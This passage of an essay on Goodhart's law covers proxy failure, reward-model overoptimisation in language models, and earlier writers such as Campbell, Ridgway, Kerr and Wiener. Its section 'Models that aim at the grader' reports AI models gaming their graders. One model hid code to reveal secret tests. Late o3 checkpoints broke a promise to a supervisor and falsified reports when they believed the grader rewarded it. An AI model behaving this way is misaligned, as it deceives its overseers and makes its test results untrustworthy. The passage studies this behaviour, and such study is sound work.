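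Regressional failure is the furthest from what Goodhart meant. Hacche tested whether the money equations estimated before the 1971 reform could still forecast afterwards. An employer who had correctly estimated the link between test scores and ability would pass Hacche's test, because her estimate would still predict ability however strictly she selected by score.

### A worse measure that still helps

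In the simplest case, a test score is M = G + ξ, where ability G and luck ξ are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an applicant scores 3, her expected ability is 1.5, because ability and luck have the same distribution and so each is expected to account for half of her score.

If luck varied more than ability, ability would get a smaller share. The general rule for means of zero, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it out, is

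E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With both variances at 1, the employer should expect ability to make up half of any score, whether the score is 1 or 6. That relationship holds at every score, but the correlation between score and ability can be weaker among the people she selects.

| Applicants selected | Lowest score accepted | Average ability | Correlation of score and ability among them |
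|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | none | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth | 1.81 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 3.29 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 5.26 | 2.80 | 0.22 |
| Top 1 in a million | 6.72 | 3.50 | 0.18 |

The correlation falls because selection narrows the spread of scores. Among the top one in a million, scores have a standard deviation of only 0.26. But among people with the same score, ability still has a standard deviation of 0.71, whatever that score is. As selection gets stricter, differences in score therefore explain less of the differences in ability.

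The measure-and-target saying is true of this employer's test, but she would be foolish to treat it as advice against using the test. The scores rank the people she has hired poorly, but hiring by score has raised their average ability by 3.5 standard deviations. She is worse off only if she takes the scores at face value, for example by promising a salary that suits an ability of 6.72. She can avoid that by halving every score, a correction much like the one in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest model.

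### Large errors and dependent errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) name this kind of outcome in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They define optimisation as accepting only cases whose proxy value exceeds a threshold m, then examine what happens as m rises without limit.

| Case | Correlation among the cases accepted | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
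| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The definitions are slightly loose. The employer's case meets the formal conditions for both of the first two rows, because the correlation is positive at every threshold but tends to zero as the threshold rises. The intended difference is presumably whether the correlation stays above some fixed positive value. The employer belongs in the benign row under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas, which give an average ability of about m/2 and a correlation of about √2/m at a high threshold m.

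In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, values become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values stay fairly common. A very high proxy score usually comes from whichever produces extreme values more readily, the goal or the error. If goal and error are independent, a heavy-tailed goal with a light-tailed error gives no Goodhart effect, and two light tails give the benign case. A light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error gives the weak case. If both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier.

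Some cheating turns the employer's test into something close to the weak case. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 steals the answers and gains 10 points, whatever her ability. At a pass mark of 3.29, this lowers the average ability of those who pass only from 1.88 to 1.87. At 6.72, the highest pass mark in the table, about 99 of every 100 people who pass have cheated, and their average ability is 0.05, barely better than a random draw. The employer could in principle still select for ability by raising the pass mark further. She could not do so if the errors had a truly heavy tail, because there would be larger errors at every level.

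Independent errors of this kind can bring the goal back down to its ordinary average but no lower. For the goal to fall below that average, the error has to depend on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has an average of 1 and cannot be negative, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is small. In one version, if the goal equals g, the chance that the error exceeds x is exp(−g(x² − 1)) for any x above 1. When the goal is close to zero, the error can then easily be very large.

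Moderate selection works well here. Accepting only scores above 4 (the top 13 per cent) raises the average goal value from 1 to about 1.8. The average falls to 0.14 for scores above 10 (the top 1 per cent) and to about 0.001 for scores above 30 (the top 0.1 per cent). Someone who tested the proxy only at a threshold of 4 would have good evidence that it worked, but wouldn't see that it fails at 30.

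An error with a lighter tail makes this worse, even though large errors are rarer overall. If x³ replaces x² in the formula, the average goal above 30 is only about 0.00004, because an error that size can now occur only where the goal is even smaller.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this distribution to show what dependence can do, so it is not evidence of how often real proxies behave this way. When goal and error are jointly normal, dependence has a much smaller effect. If their variances are a and b, and their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is c, the expected goal rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each extra point of proxy. With a = 2 and b = 1, that is 0.67 if they are independent, 0.75 if c = −0.5 and 0.63 if c = 0.5. The rate is negative only when a + c is negative. The proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal in the whole population, so anyone with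 data on both could see from the start that it was useless.

The same calculation gives another reason not to judge a proxy by its correlation with the goal among the selected cases. Negative covariance raises the expected value of the goal but lowers that correlation, while positive covariance does the reverse. An employer who chooses between two tests by how well they rank the people she has already hired could easily pick the worse one.

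Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under heavy optimisation. They reason that the gap between what developers want and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want to limit how far developers optimise such systems. The argument about the breaking point is stronger, as the numbers above illustrate. But the strong case also requires a particular kind of dependence, and not knowing what the error looks like is no evidence that it has that form.

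### Goals with parts missing

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something that matters, even without luck or measurement error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world described by several attributes, all of which a person values. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

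Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

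Say the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, which uses up the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. The proxy is then 10, but the system can still raise it, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy and utility are then both 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

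That final state illustrates a general result. If the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could give up a little more of it to increase an attribute the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with the example of King Midas, who gained gold and lost food in this way. Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory that maximises output until its owner is bankrupt has much the same structure.

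Driving the missing attributes to their minimum need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. This tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or takes more resources than the last. The second condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy, by any method, leaves utility below it.

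Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. The best state within the budget has both at 3.32. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, a utility of 4.25. Utility therefore falls from 6 if we start with 3 of each good, but rises slightly from 4 if we start with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be what distinguishes harm from benefit.

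The damage is limited because beauty has a lower limit. If beauty could fall to −100, maximising happiness would bring utility down to about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition, so Neth has not found a mistake in their theorem. He objects to their broader summary, which says that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people "arbitrarily worse off".

Neth also considers compactness too demanding, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states, maximising happiness leads to the same bad choice as before, but compactness no longer holds. Proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

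Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then fails to reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation then leaves things worse than they are today. The starting point with 3 of each good satisfies Actual Balance, but the one with 2 of each does not.

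Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the harm follows from it in one short step. A decision-maker can still use it to work out what to check. A university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish could ask whether any number of papers would make up for papers of no significance at all. If no number would, the department should not maximise the count. The result is about the end of the process, however, and does not show how soon the harm begins.

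The possible harm depends on what the proxy leaves unprotected. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an AI system's results with two reference values: the value people would have if nobody deployed the system, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They expect the second to be typically far worse, because past human activity has arranged the world to suit people. In the weak case, an employer whose test has failed hires an average applicant, which is a disappointment, but a powerful system that left the world no better than a random arrangement of it would undo most of what people have built.

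Earlier in 2026, the same research group had argued in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that virtually any objective defined by outcomes becomes catastrophic under fairly natural conditions if the system is capable enough. Preventing this through the objective alone would require its designer to supply a prohibitive amount of information. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophic outcomes remain possible in toy models even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. Both results come from models, and how far they apply depends on whether real systems search as widely as those in the models.

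Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The robot can hold the missing attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or a person can revise the proxy as the robot works, always including the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up, each step improves utility.

Neth replies that these remedies need measurements of every attribute, and people use proxies because they lack such measurements. He prefers the modest rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. British ministers did something like this in 1980, when they cut interest rates although £M3 was far above its target range. The rule depends on noticing other signs of trouble before the damage is done.

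### Overoptimised reward models

The best measurements of how a proxy fails when it is optimised come from the training of AI language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

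*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a miniature example. A language model gives one of three answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks excellent on ordinary output, where its correlation with quality is 0.88. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the developer draws five answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84, because the five usually include a good answer and seldom a bad one. With 100 draws, the average falls to 0.47, because the chance that at least one is bad has risen to 87 per cent.

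Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real language models in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. The first was to draw n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. The second was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model itself towards higher scores.

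The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score continued to climb. For the method of drawing n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gold score is highest at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β all the benefit has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies did better, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly of any use.

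Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to 60,000. The breaking point was therefore fairly predictable in this case, contrary to Maier and colleagues' general claim. But this was possible only because the researchers could look up the gold score, and a developer who could do that for the real goal would not need a proxy.

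Luck alone could not have caused the fall. If errors are normal and independent of the goal, the goal's expected value always rises with the proxy score, as in the employer example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

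This experiment meets the four-part test for the 1975 sentence more clearly than anything in the British monetary record. The proxy predicted the gold score on ordinary answers, the researchers used it to control the language model, and its predictions got worse. They varied the amount of optimisation while holding the reward model fixed, so no equivalent of the 1971 banking reform obscured the cause. The main reservation is that the gold model stood in for a person, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose when they compare two answers and what they want.

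*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits some newer training methods, which learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow the decline by retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments, but they gain less each time. Gao and colleagues similarly calculated that the benefit of k rounds of retraining grows with log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

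The survey also quotes the measure-and-target wording of Goodhart's law and states that the 2022 experiments prove it. The experiments are good evidence for the proxy principle, but they can't prove a claim about all measures, and a thermostat is still a counterexample to that claim.

The most informative newer measurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias. Their *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest average gold score that selection could reach.

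That peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A five-hundredfold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost as well, but both fit far better than a formula in which the benefit grows in proportion to the data.

Aouad and colleagues explain the result with a model in which someone chooses among independent normal variables after seeing noisy comparisons between them. The gain in that model is at most

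σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted distance from the original model (the square of Gao and colleagues' d), and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. The smaller term sets the limit. If K is well below log(pM), the developer is wasting information, and if it is well above, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

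The good fit suggests that, up to the peak, reward models have light-tailed errors, much like the employer's test. This is some evidence against treating the strong case as the default, but the formula describes only the height of the peak, and the strong case concerns what happens far beyond it.

### Models that aim at the grader

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down once models could do so. More recent models sometimes work against their tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

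Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a related tendency. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that shares their aims, so the developers can't use its scores to tell which kind they have.

To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style attributed to the grader in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. They repeated the test with the company's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional European law as a control.

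They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, little changed from version to version.

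The most striking numbers came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

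In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to the company's leadership. The late version therefore broke its promise most often when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap widened similarly between the early and late versions.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. But the results come from a single training run, and models that companies release also go through safety training. The study doesn't measure how far a proxy and a goal separate as optimisation increases, so it can't show whether the 2022 formulas still hold for such models.

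It does point to a weakness in retraining as a remedy. When a proxy fails because of a gap in its data, as when it rewards answers that are too long, a better reward model can correct it. But a model that tracks its grader would also adapt to the corrected grader, and developers who penalise its bad behaviour in tests may only teach it more about what the tests reward.

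## Who else described the problem before 1975?

People also learn what their assessors reward, and several writers had described the results before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. They wrote about employment offices, police records, school tests and Soviet factories rather than monetary policy. An earlier account anticipated Goodhart's 1975 sentence if it passes the four-part test, which requires an observed relationship that weakens because someone uses it for control.

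### Ridgway's performance measures

V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* appeared in 1956, when American managers were measuring more and more of their organisations' work. Ridgway collected evidence of how their staff responded to single measures, sets of measures, and composites that combine several measures into one score.

His best-known example of a single measure came from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had studied an American public employment office. The office existed to find people jobs, but it judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they hurried through the interviews and gave less attention to finding suitable jobs.

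Suppose an interviewer works 40 hours a week. If she gives each client an hour, she sees 40 people and finds jobs for 16. If she gives each client half an hour, she sees 80 people and finds jobs for 8. An official who looks at the records of her hour-long interviews will conclude that 10 interviews produce 4 jobs. If he then sets her a target of 80 interviews a week, he will expect 32 jobs and get 8, although she has held every interview and recorded it honestly.

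The office could also count the jobs. Ridgway objected that an interviewer judged on several measures doesn't know how to balance them, so she has to guess whether 10 more interviews are worth one job fewer. A composite measure settles this with weights, but the weights may be wrong. With 1 point for an interview and 3 for a job, hurrying still scores better, by 104 to 88. With 10 points for a job, the careful week scores better, by 200 to 160. Even then, the interviewer can raise her score by concentrating on the clients who are easiest to place. Ridgway concluded that all three kinds of measure can harm an organisation.

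Ridgway also suspected that a measure could change behaviour even when managers collected it only for information, because staff would take it as a sign of what mattered. This goes further than Goodhart's 1975 sentence, which requires somebody to apply pressure. But Ridgway was concerned with harm to the organisation, not with the loss of a statistical relationship. Unlike the official in the example, nobody in his employment office had worked out from past data how many jobs an interview produced.

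Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science, added a reason why such measures fail. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971, pages 295–296), he argued that if a task has complex or subtle goals but administrators judge it by crude measures, the people skilled enough to do it properly can also satisfy the measures while pursuing their own aims. For example, a chemist who can recognise an important result probably also knows how to spread it over three papers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is adversarial failure. Ravetz's point is about skill and motive, however, and does not depend on any regularity in past data.

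### Campbell's social indicators

The American psychologist Donald Campbell has a much better claim to have described the problem before Goodhart. He wanted governments to treat their reforms as experiments and measure the results honestly, so he needed to know when he could trust official statistics. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) warned that once the public used records as social indicators (statistics on the state of society), officials would change their record keeping for political reasons. He added that using records this way would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action", and that governments might legislate to change the figures rather than solve the problems.

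Campbell used the Chicago police as one example. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the force, reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this, because he was also reforming the bookkeeping. Campbell thought that if Wilson had left the records alone, resentful patrolmen would have created a crime wave anyway by writing down complaints they used to ignore. The homicide figures hardly moved, which suggested to Campbell that some measures are harder to distort than others. The rise in reported thefts is not a case of Goodhart's Law, since the new figures were probably more accurate than the old ones.

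Campbell's other example is much closer to Goodhart's law. Germany changed its divorce law in 1900 and the divorce rate shifted, but Campbell saw no sign that marriages had become happier or more stable. He thought the law had only made the divorce rate "a less valid indicator of marital discord and separation."

This closely resembles Steele's wedding-ring example. The divorce rate had been some guide to unhappy marriages because some unhappy couples divorced. The new law affected divorce but not unhappiness, so the relationship between them weakened, even if the courts counted every divorce correctly. The second part, use for control, is doubtful. Campbell does not establish that legislators were trying to reduce discord through the divorce rate, and they may simply have disapproved of divorce. He also had no separate measure of discord to show that the relationship had weakened.

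Two years later, Campbell made a more general point in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*. The paper circulated widely, and he based talks to two American psychological associations on it in 1971, but no journal printed the original version until twenty years later. In it, he emphasised that indicators are likely to "change in validity once they become foci of social decisionmaking" (Campbell, 1991). An indicator's validity is its relationship to the thing it is supposed to indicate, so this sentence makes most of the same claim as Goodhart's. Both sentences also depend on reading "once" causally.

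The main difference is that Campbell wrote "change" where Goodhart wrote "collapse". Campbell thought officials whose records came under scrutiny might keep them better or more defensively. He didn't predict which, so his view was closer to the warning in the Bank of England's 1970 study than to Goodhart's 1975 sentence.

Campbell also suggested a test of the idea. Researchers would regularly visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records. A year later, they would compare the quality of those records with the quality of records at the unvisited agencies. This experiment could show that scrutiny had caused the change, which the British monetary record cannot.

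### The famous wording

What people now call Campbell's law came later. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, offered two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The first is that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that this use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

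Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. In Chicago, people distrusted the voting figures, which had elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell agreed with them, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. In the 1971 paper, he had already drawn the same lesson from elections. He expected that if opinion surveys began to influence welfare spending, people would exaggerate their complaints and organisers would stuff the ballot.

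Police clearance rates illustrate both laws. Some forces judged themselves by this rate, the share of reported crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. If a town has 100 burglaries and the police have solved 20, one man who confesses to 15 more raises the clearance rate from 20 to 35 per cent. The rate becomes less accurate, and a man who has either committed many burglaries or lied about them is released sooner.

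Campbell's example from education comes closest to the popular saying. In Texarkana, private contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching. But when scores become the goal, he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort the teaching. This is the same idea as the measure-and-target saying, which Strathern published about two decades later.

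Campbell and Ridgway disagreed about using several indicators at once. Campbell had recommended it in 1969 and in 1976 still thought it might help, though he acknowledged Ridgway's doubts. They may both have been right, because they had different uses in mind. The interviewer in the earlier example can't work out from a second figure how to divide her time, but her supervisor can see from it that 10 interviews now produce one job instead of four. Campbell mainly wanted to detect such failures. In the Texarkana case, an outside evaluator discovered the coaching.

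### Rodamar's case for Campbell

In 2018 Jeff Rodamar argued in *There Ought to Be a Law! Campbell versus Goodhart* that Campbell came first. His case, as summarised in *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, rests on conference presentations that Campbell gave in May and October 1974, with forerunners from about 1969. Goodhart did not speak in Sydney until July 1975. Rodamar's argument seems to have influenced Manheim (2020). In a November 2018 draft of *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim wrote that Campbell and Goodhart had noted the problem independently, but the January 2020 version puts Campbell first and cites Rodamar.

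According to the title page of Campbell's 1976 paper, he presented "a version" of it in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The printed text cites work from 1975, so he revised it after that meeting, and the famous sentence may not have been in the version his audience heard. This uncertainty matters less because the 1971 paper already has the central idea.

The 1969 article contains rough versions of both of Campbell's later laws. Its warning about politically motivated record keeping became the law about corruption pressures, and its warning about indicators as goals became the law about distorted social processes. The article lacks the claim that the damage grows with use ("the more ... the more"), and no single sentence states the law for every indicator. It is a fairly complete early version of Campbell's law, but only the divorce example is close to the 1975 sentence.

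If early versions count for Campbell, they should count for Goodhart too. Campbell is about a year ahead whether we compare the early warnings or the named laws. His first warning appeared in 1969 and the Bank of England's in 1970. Campbell's law dates from 1974, if the Visegrád version contained it, and Goodhart's from 1975.

Campbell can be said to have stated a general law before Goodhart, but he was not the first to describe the problem. In 1969 he cited Etzioni and Lehman's *Some Dangers in "Valid" Social Measurement* (1967) for his points about record keeping and divorce. The paper described how social measurement can harm planning, for instance when a measure captures only part of the concept it stands for. In 1976 he cited Ridgway, who had written about the problem twenty years earlier.

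### Does Campbell's law need corruption?

Defenders of Goodhart's originality can argue that he and Campbell described different things. According to Manheim, Campbell studied how metrics distort behaviour and lead people to exploit them, while Goodhart noticed "a structural breakdown in inference". Corruption appears in both of Campbell's laws but not in Goodhart's 1975 sentence.

The reply is right about the famous wording, but Campbell's examples are broader than his wording. Neither the divorce case nor his example from Soviet industry involves dishonesty. He wrote that the value, weight and number of a factory's products had all been useful summaries of its productivity before Soviet planners set quantitative production goals. Once planners made one of these the official goal, factories distorted their production to suit it. A nail factory made its largest nails if its target was for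 weight and its smallest if the target was for number.

Suppose a factory makes 10 tonnes of nails a month in the sizes builders need. Planners then order 15 tonnes, and the factory delivers 15 tonnes of huge nails that hardly anyone can use. The factory reports the weight accurately, but weight is no longer a guide to useful output. This case satisfies all four parts of the test.

A more lasting difference is in what each law covers. Campbell wrote about indicators, which people intend as measures of something else. Goodhart's law is broader in that it applies to any observed regularity, even when nobody thinks of one quantity as a measure of the other, as with £M3 and national income or ring sales and births. But Campbell's law also includes damage to the activity itself, which Goodhart's sentence leaves out.

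### Kerr's rewards

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in December 1975, five months after the Sydney conference but before the proceedings came out. He is therefore a contemporary of Goodhart rather than a forerunner. He argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but mostly reward research.

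One of his cases fits Goodhart's Law quite well. An insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. Staff therefore followed an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

Suppose 100 unclear claims arrive, half worth $200 and half worth $300. If the staff pay $200 on every claim, they underpay 50 customers and may receive 50 complaints. If they pay $300 on every claim, they overpay 50 customers and receive no complaints. They make 50 mistakes either way, so the number of complaints no longer indicates the number of mistakes.

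Many of Kerr's other cases involve no measure. He contrasted American soldiers in the Second World War, who could go home when they had won, with those in Vietnam, who could go home when their tour of duty ended. The Vietnam rule gave a soldier more reason to stay out of danger than to win. Kerr was writing about incentives, and a reward can be badly chosen from the start, without any earlier statistical relationship breaking down.

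| Text | Relationship observed? | Used for control? | Weakens because of that use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgway, 1956 | Mostly assumed | Yes | Implied |
| Campbell, 1969 (divorce) | Assumed | Doubtful | Yes, though without a separate measure |
| Campbell, 1971 paper | Assumed | Yes | Changes, in either direction |
| Ravetz, 1971 | No | Yes | Implied |
| Kerr, 1975 | Rarely | Yes | In some cases |
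| Campbell, 1976 (Soviet output) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Independent discovery or a shared source?

Ridgway's and Campbell's accounts are not independent. In the pages where he states his laws, Campbell cites Ridgway's article and Blau's study of an employment office, which Ridgway had also used. For Soviet industry, he relied on 1950s books by David Granick and Joseph Berliner. Ridgway and Campbell therefore agree partly because they drew on the same few studies, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

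No such link connects Campbell with Goodhart. Campbell's sources for the laws are studies of police, schools, offices and factories, while the notes to Goodhart's Sydney paper cite research on money and banking. This is good evidence that the two men reached their conclusions independently, but not proof, since people don't cite everything they have read or heard. Each also had enough material of his own to do so.

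Goodhart and Campbell might have described the problem at almost the same time because they had both experienced government by numbers. According to *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, decades of economic management, Soviet planning and military systems analysis had made the insight almost inevitable by the mid-1970s. Campbell's examples give this some support. He described how the American army in Vietnam began to count enemy bodies because earlier casualty estimates were unbelievably high, then used the count to judge its units. Having bodies to count became a goal in itself, which he connected with the massacre at My Lai.

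But the explanation is hard to test, as acknowledged in the same note, because someone can always say afterwards that the time was ripe. The timing is also less striking than it looks, because people searching for precursors to a 1975 remark tend to look at the years just before it, and because Ridgway had made many of the same observations in 1956. The citations can show that Campbell knew Ridgway's work, and they give no sign that Goodhart knew Campbell's, but they can't show that the experience of government by numbers led either man to his law.

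## Did Wiener's 1948 remarks on the social sciences anticipate the law?

Norbert Wiener described a problem with social statistics eight years before Ridgway did, at the end of a chapter on information and society in *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He was answering friends who thought people had learned to control their material surroundings much better than their societies, and hoped his methods would help them improve their control of society. His introduction names two anthropologists, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, who had urged him to spend much of his energy on social and economic problems. He declined because he thought people with such hopes misunderstood why the natural sciences had succeeded.

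### Loose coupling and short runs

Wiener argued that every great success in exact science had come in a field where the observer is fairly isolated from the thing observed. He called the connection between the two their coupling. An astronomer is loosely coupled to the planets because nothing he does can visibly move them. An atomic physicist can disturb a single particle a great deal, but he mostly wants to know the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles, which one disturbance hardly affects.

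Social scientists have neither advantage, since they are the same size as the people they study and live about as long. Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had investigated would ever be quite the same afterwards. He added that many missionaries, when they first wrote down a language, had turned their own misunderstandings of it into permanent rules. He also wrote that "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market."

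His second argument was that social scientists have only short runs of data. Economists mostly want to predict business cycles that affect people within their own lifetimes, so they can't average over thousands of them. A longer record helps only if conditions stayed much the same, just as a wider lens gives a sharper image only if the glass is uniform. In the introduction, Wiener saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap.

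Wiener concluded that results in the social sciences could never be good to more than "a very few decimal places". He did not want to neglect these sciences, but he thought that people would have to leave much of the subject to historians.

The argument about short runs applies well to the British money studies. Goodhart and Crockett had only a short series for M3, and a longer one would have combined years before and after the 1971 reform. But this argument has nothing to do with Goodhart's law, because the Bessemer process made the old steel figures a poor guide even though no one had used them for control. If Wiener anticipated the law in this chapter, he did so in the argument about coupling.

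### Inquiry or control?

The coupling passage meets only some of the four-part test. It is about economic and social data and describes a disturbance that the investigator causes. But it names no relationship between two quantities, and the investigator disturbs the market by studying it, not by trying to control it.

The best case that Wiener's remarks anticipated the law relies on their context. His friends wanted to understand society to improve it, so he may have meant "investigation" to include the use people make of the results. A few pages earlier, he described the market as a game whose players break their agreements whenever they can profit from it. If such players learn that certain shares tend to do well, they will buy those shares until the price has risen and the advantage is gone.

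McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect. They tracked the returns from investing on each of 97 variables that researchers had found to predict which shares would do best. Returns were 26 per cent lower outside the period of the original study and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1 per cent a month in the original data would have earned 0.74 per cent a month outside that period and 0.42 per cent after publication.

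The first fall may have happened because the original results were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. This is a good example of an observed regularity that weakens because people use it, although the investors were trying to make money, not to control the market.

However, it supports Goodhart better than Wiener. The researchers had finished their investigation before they published it, and the further fall came when other people acted on the results. An investigator who kept such a discovery private would not have upset the market.

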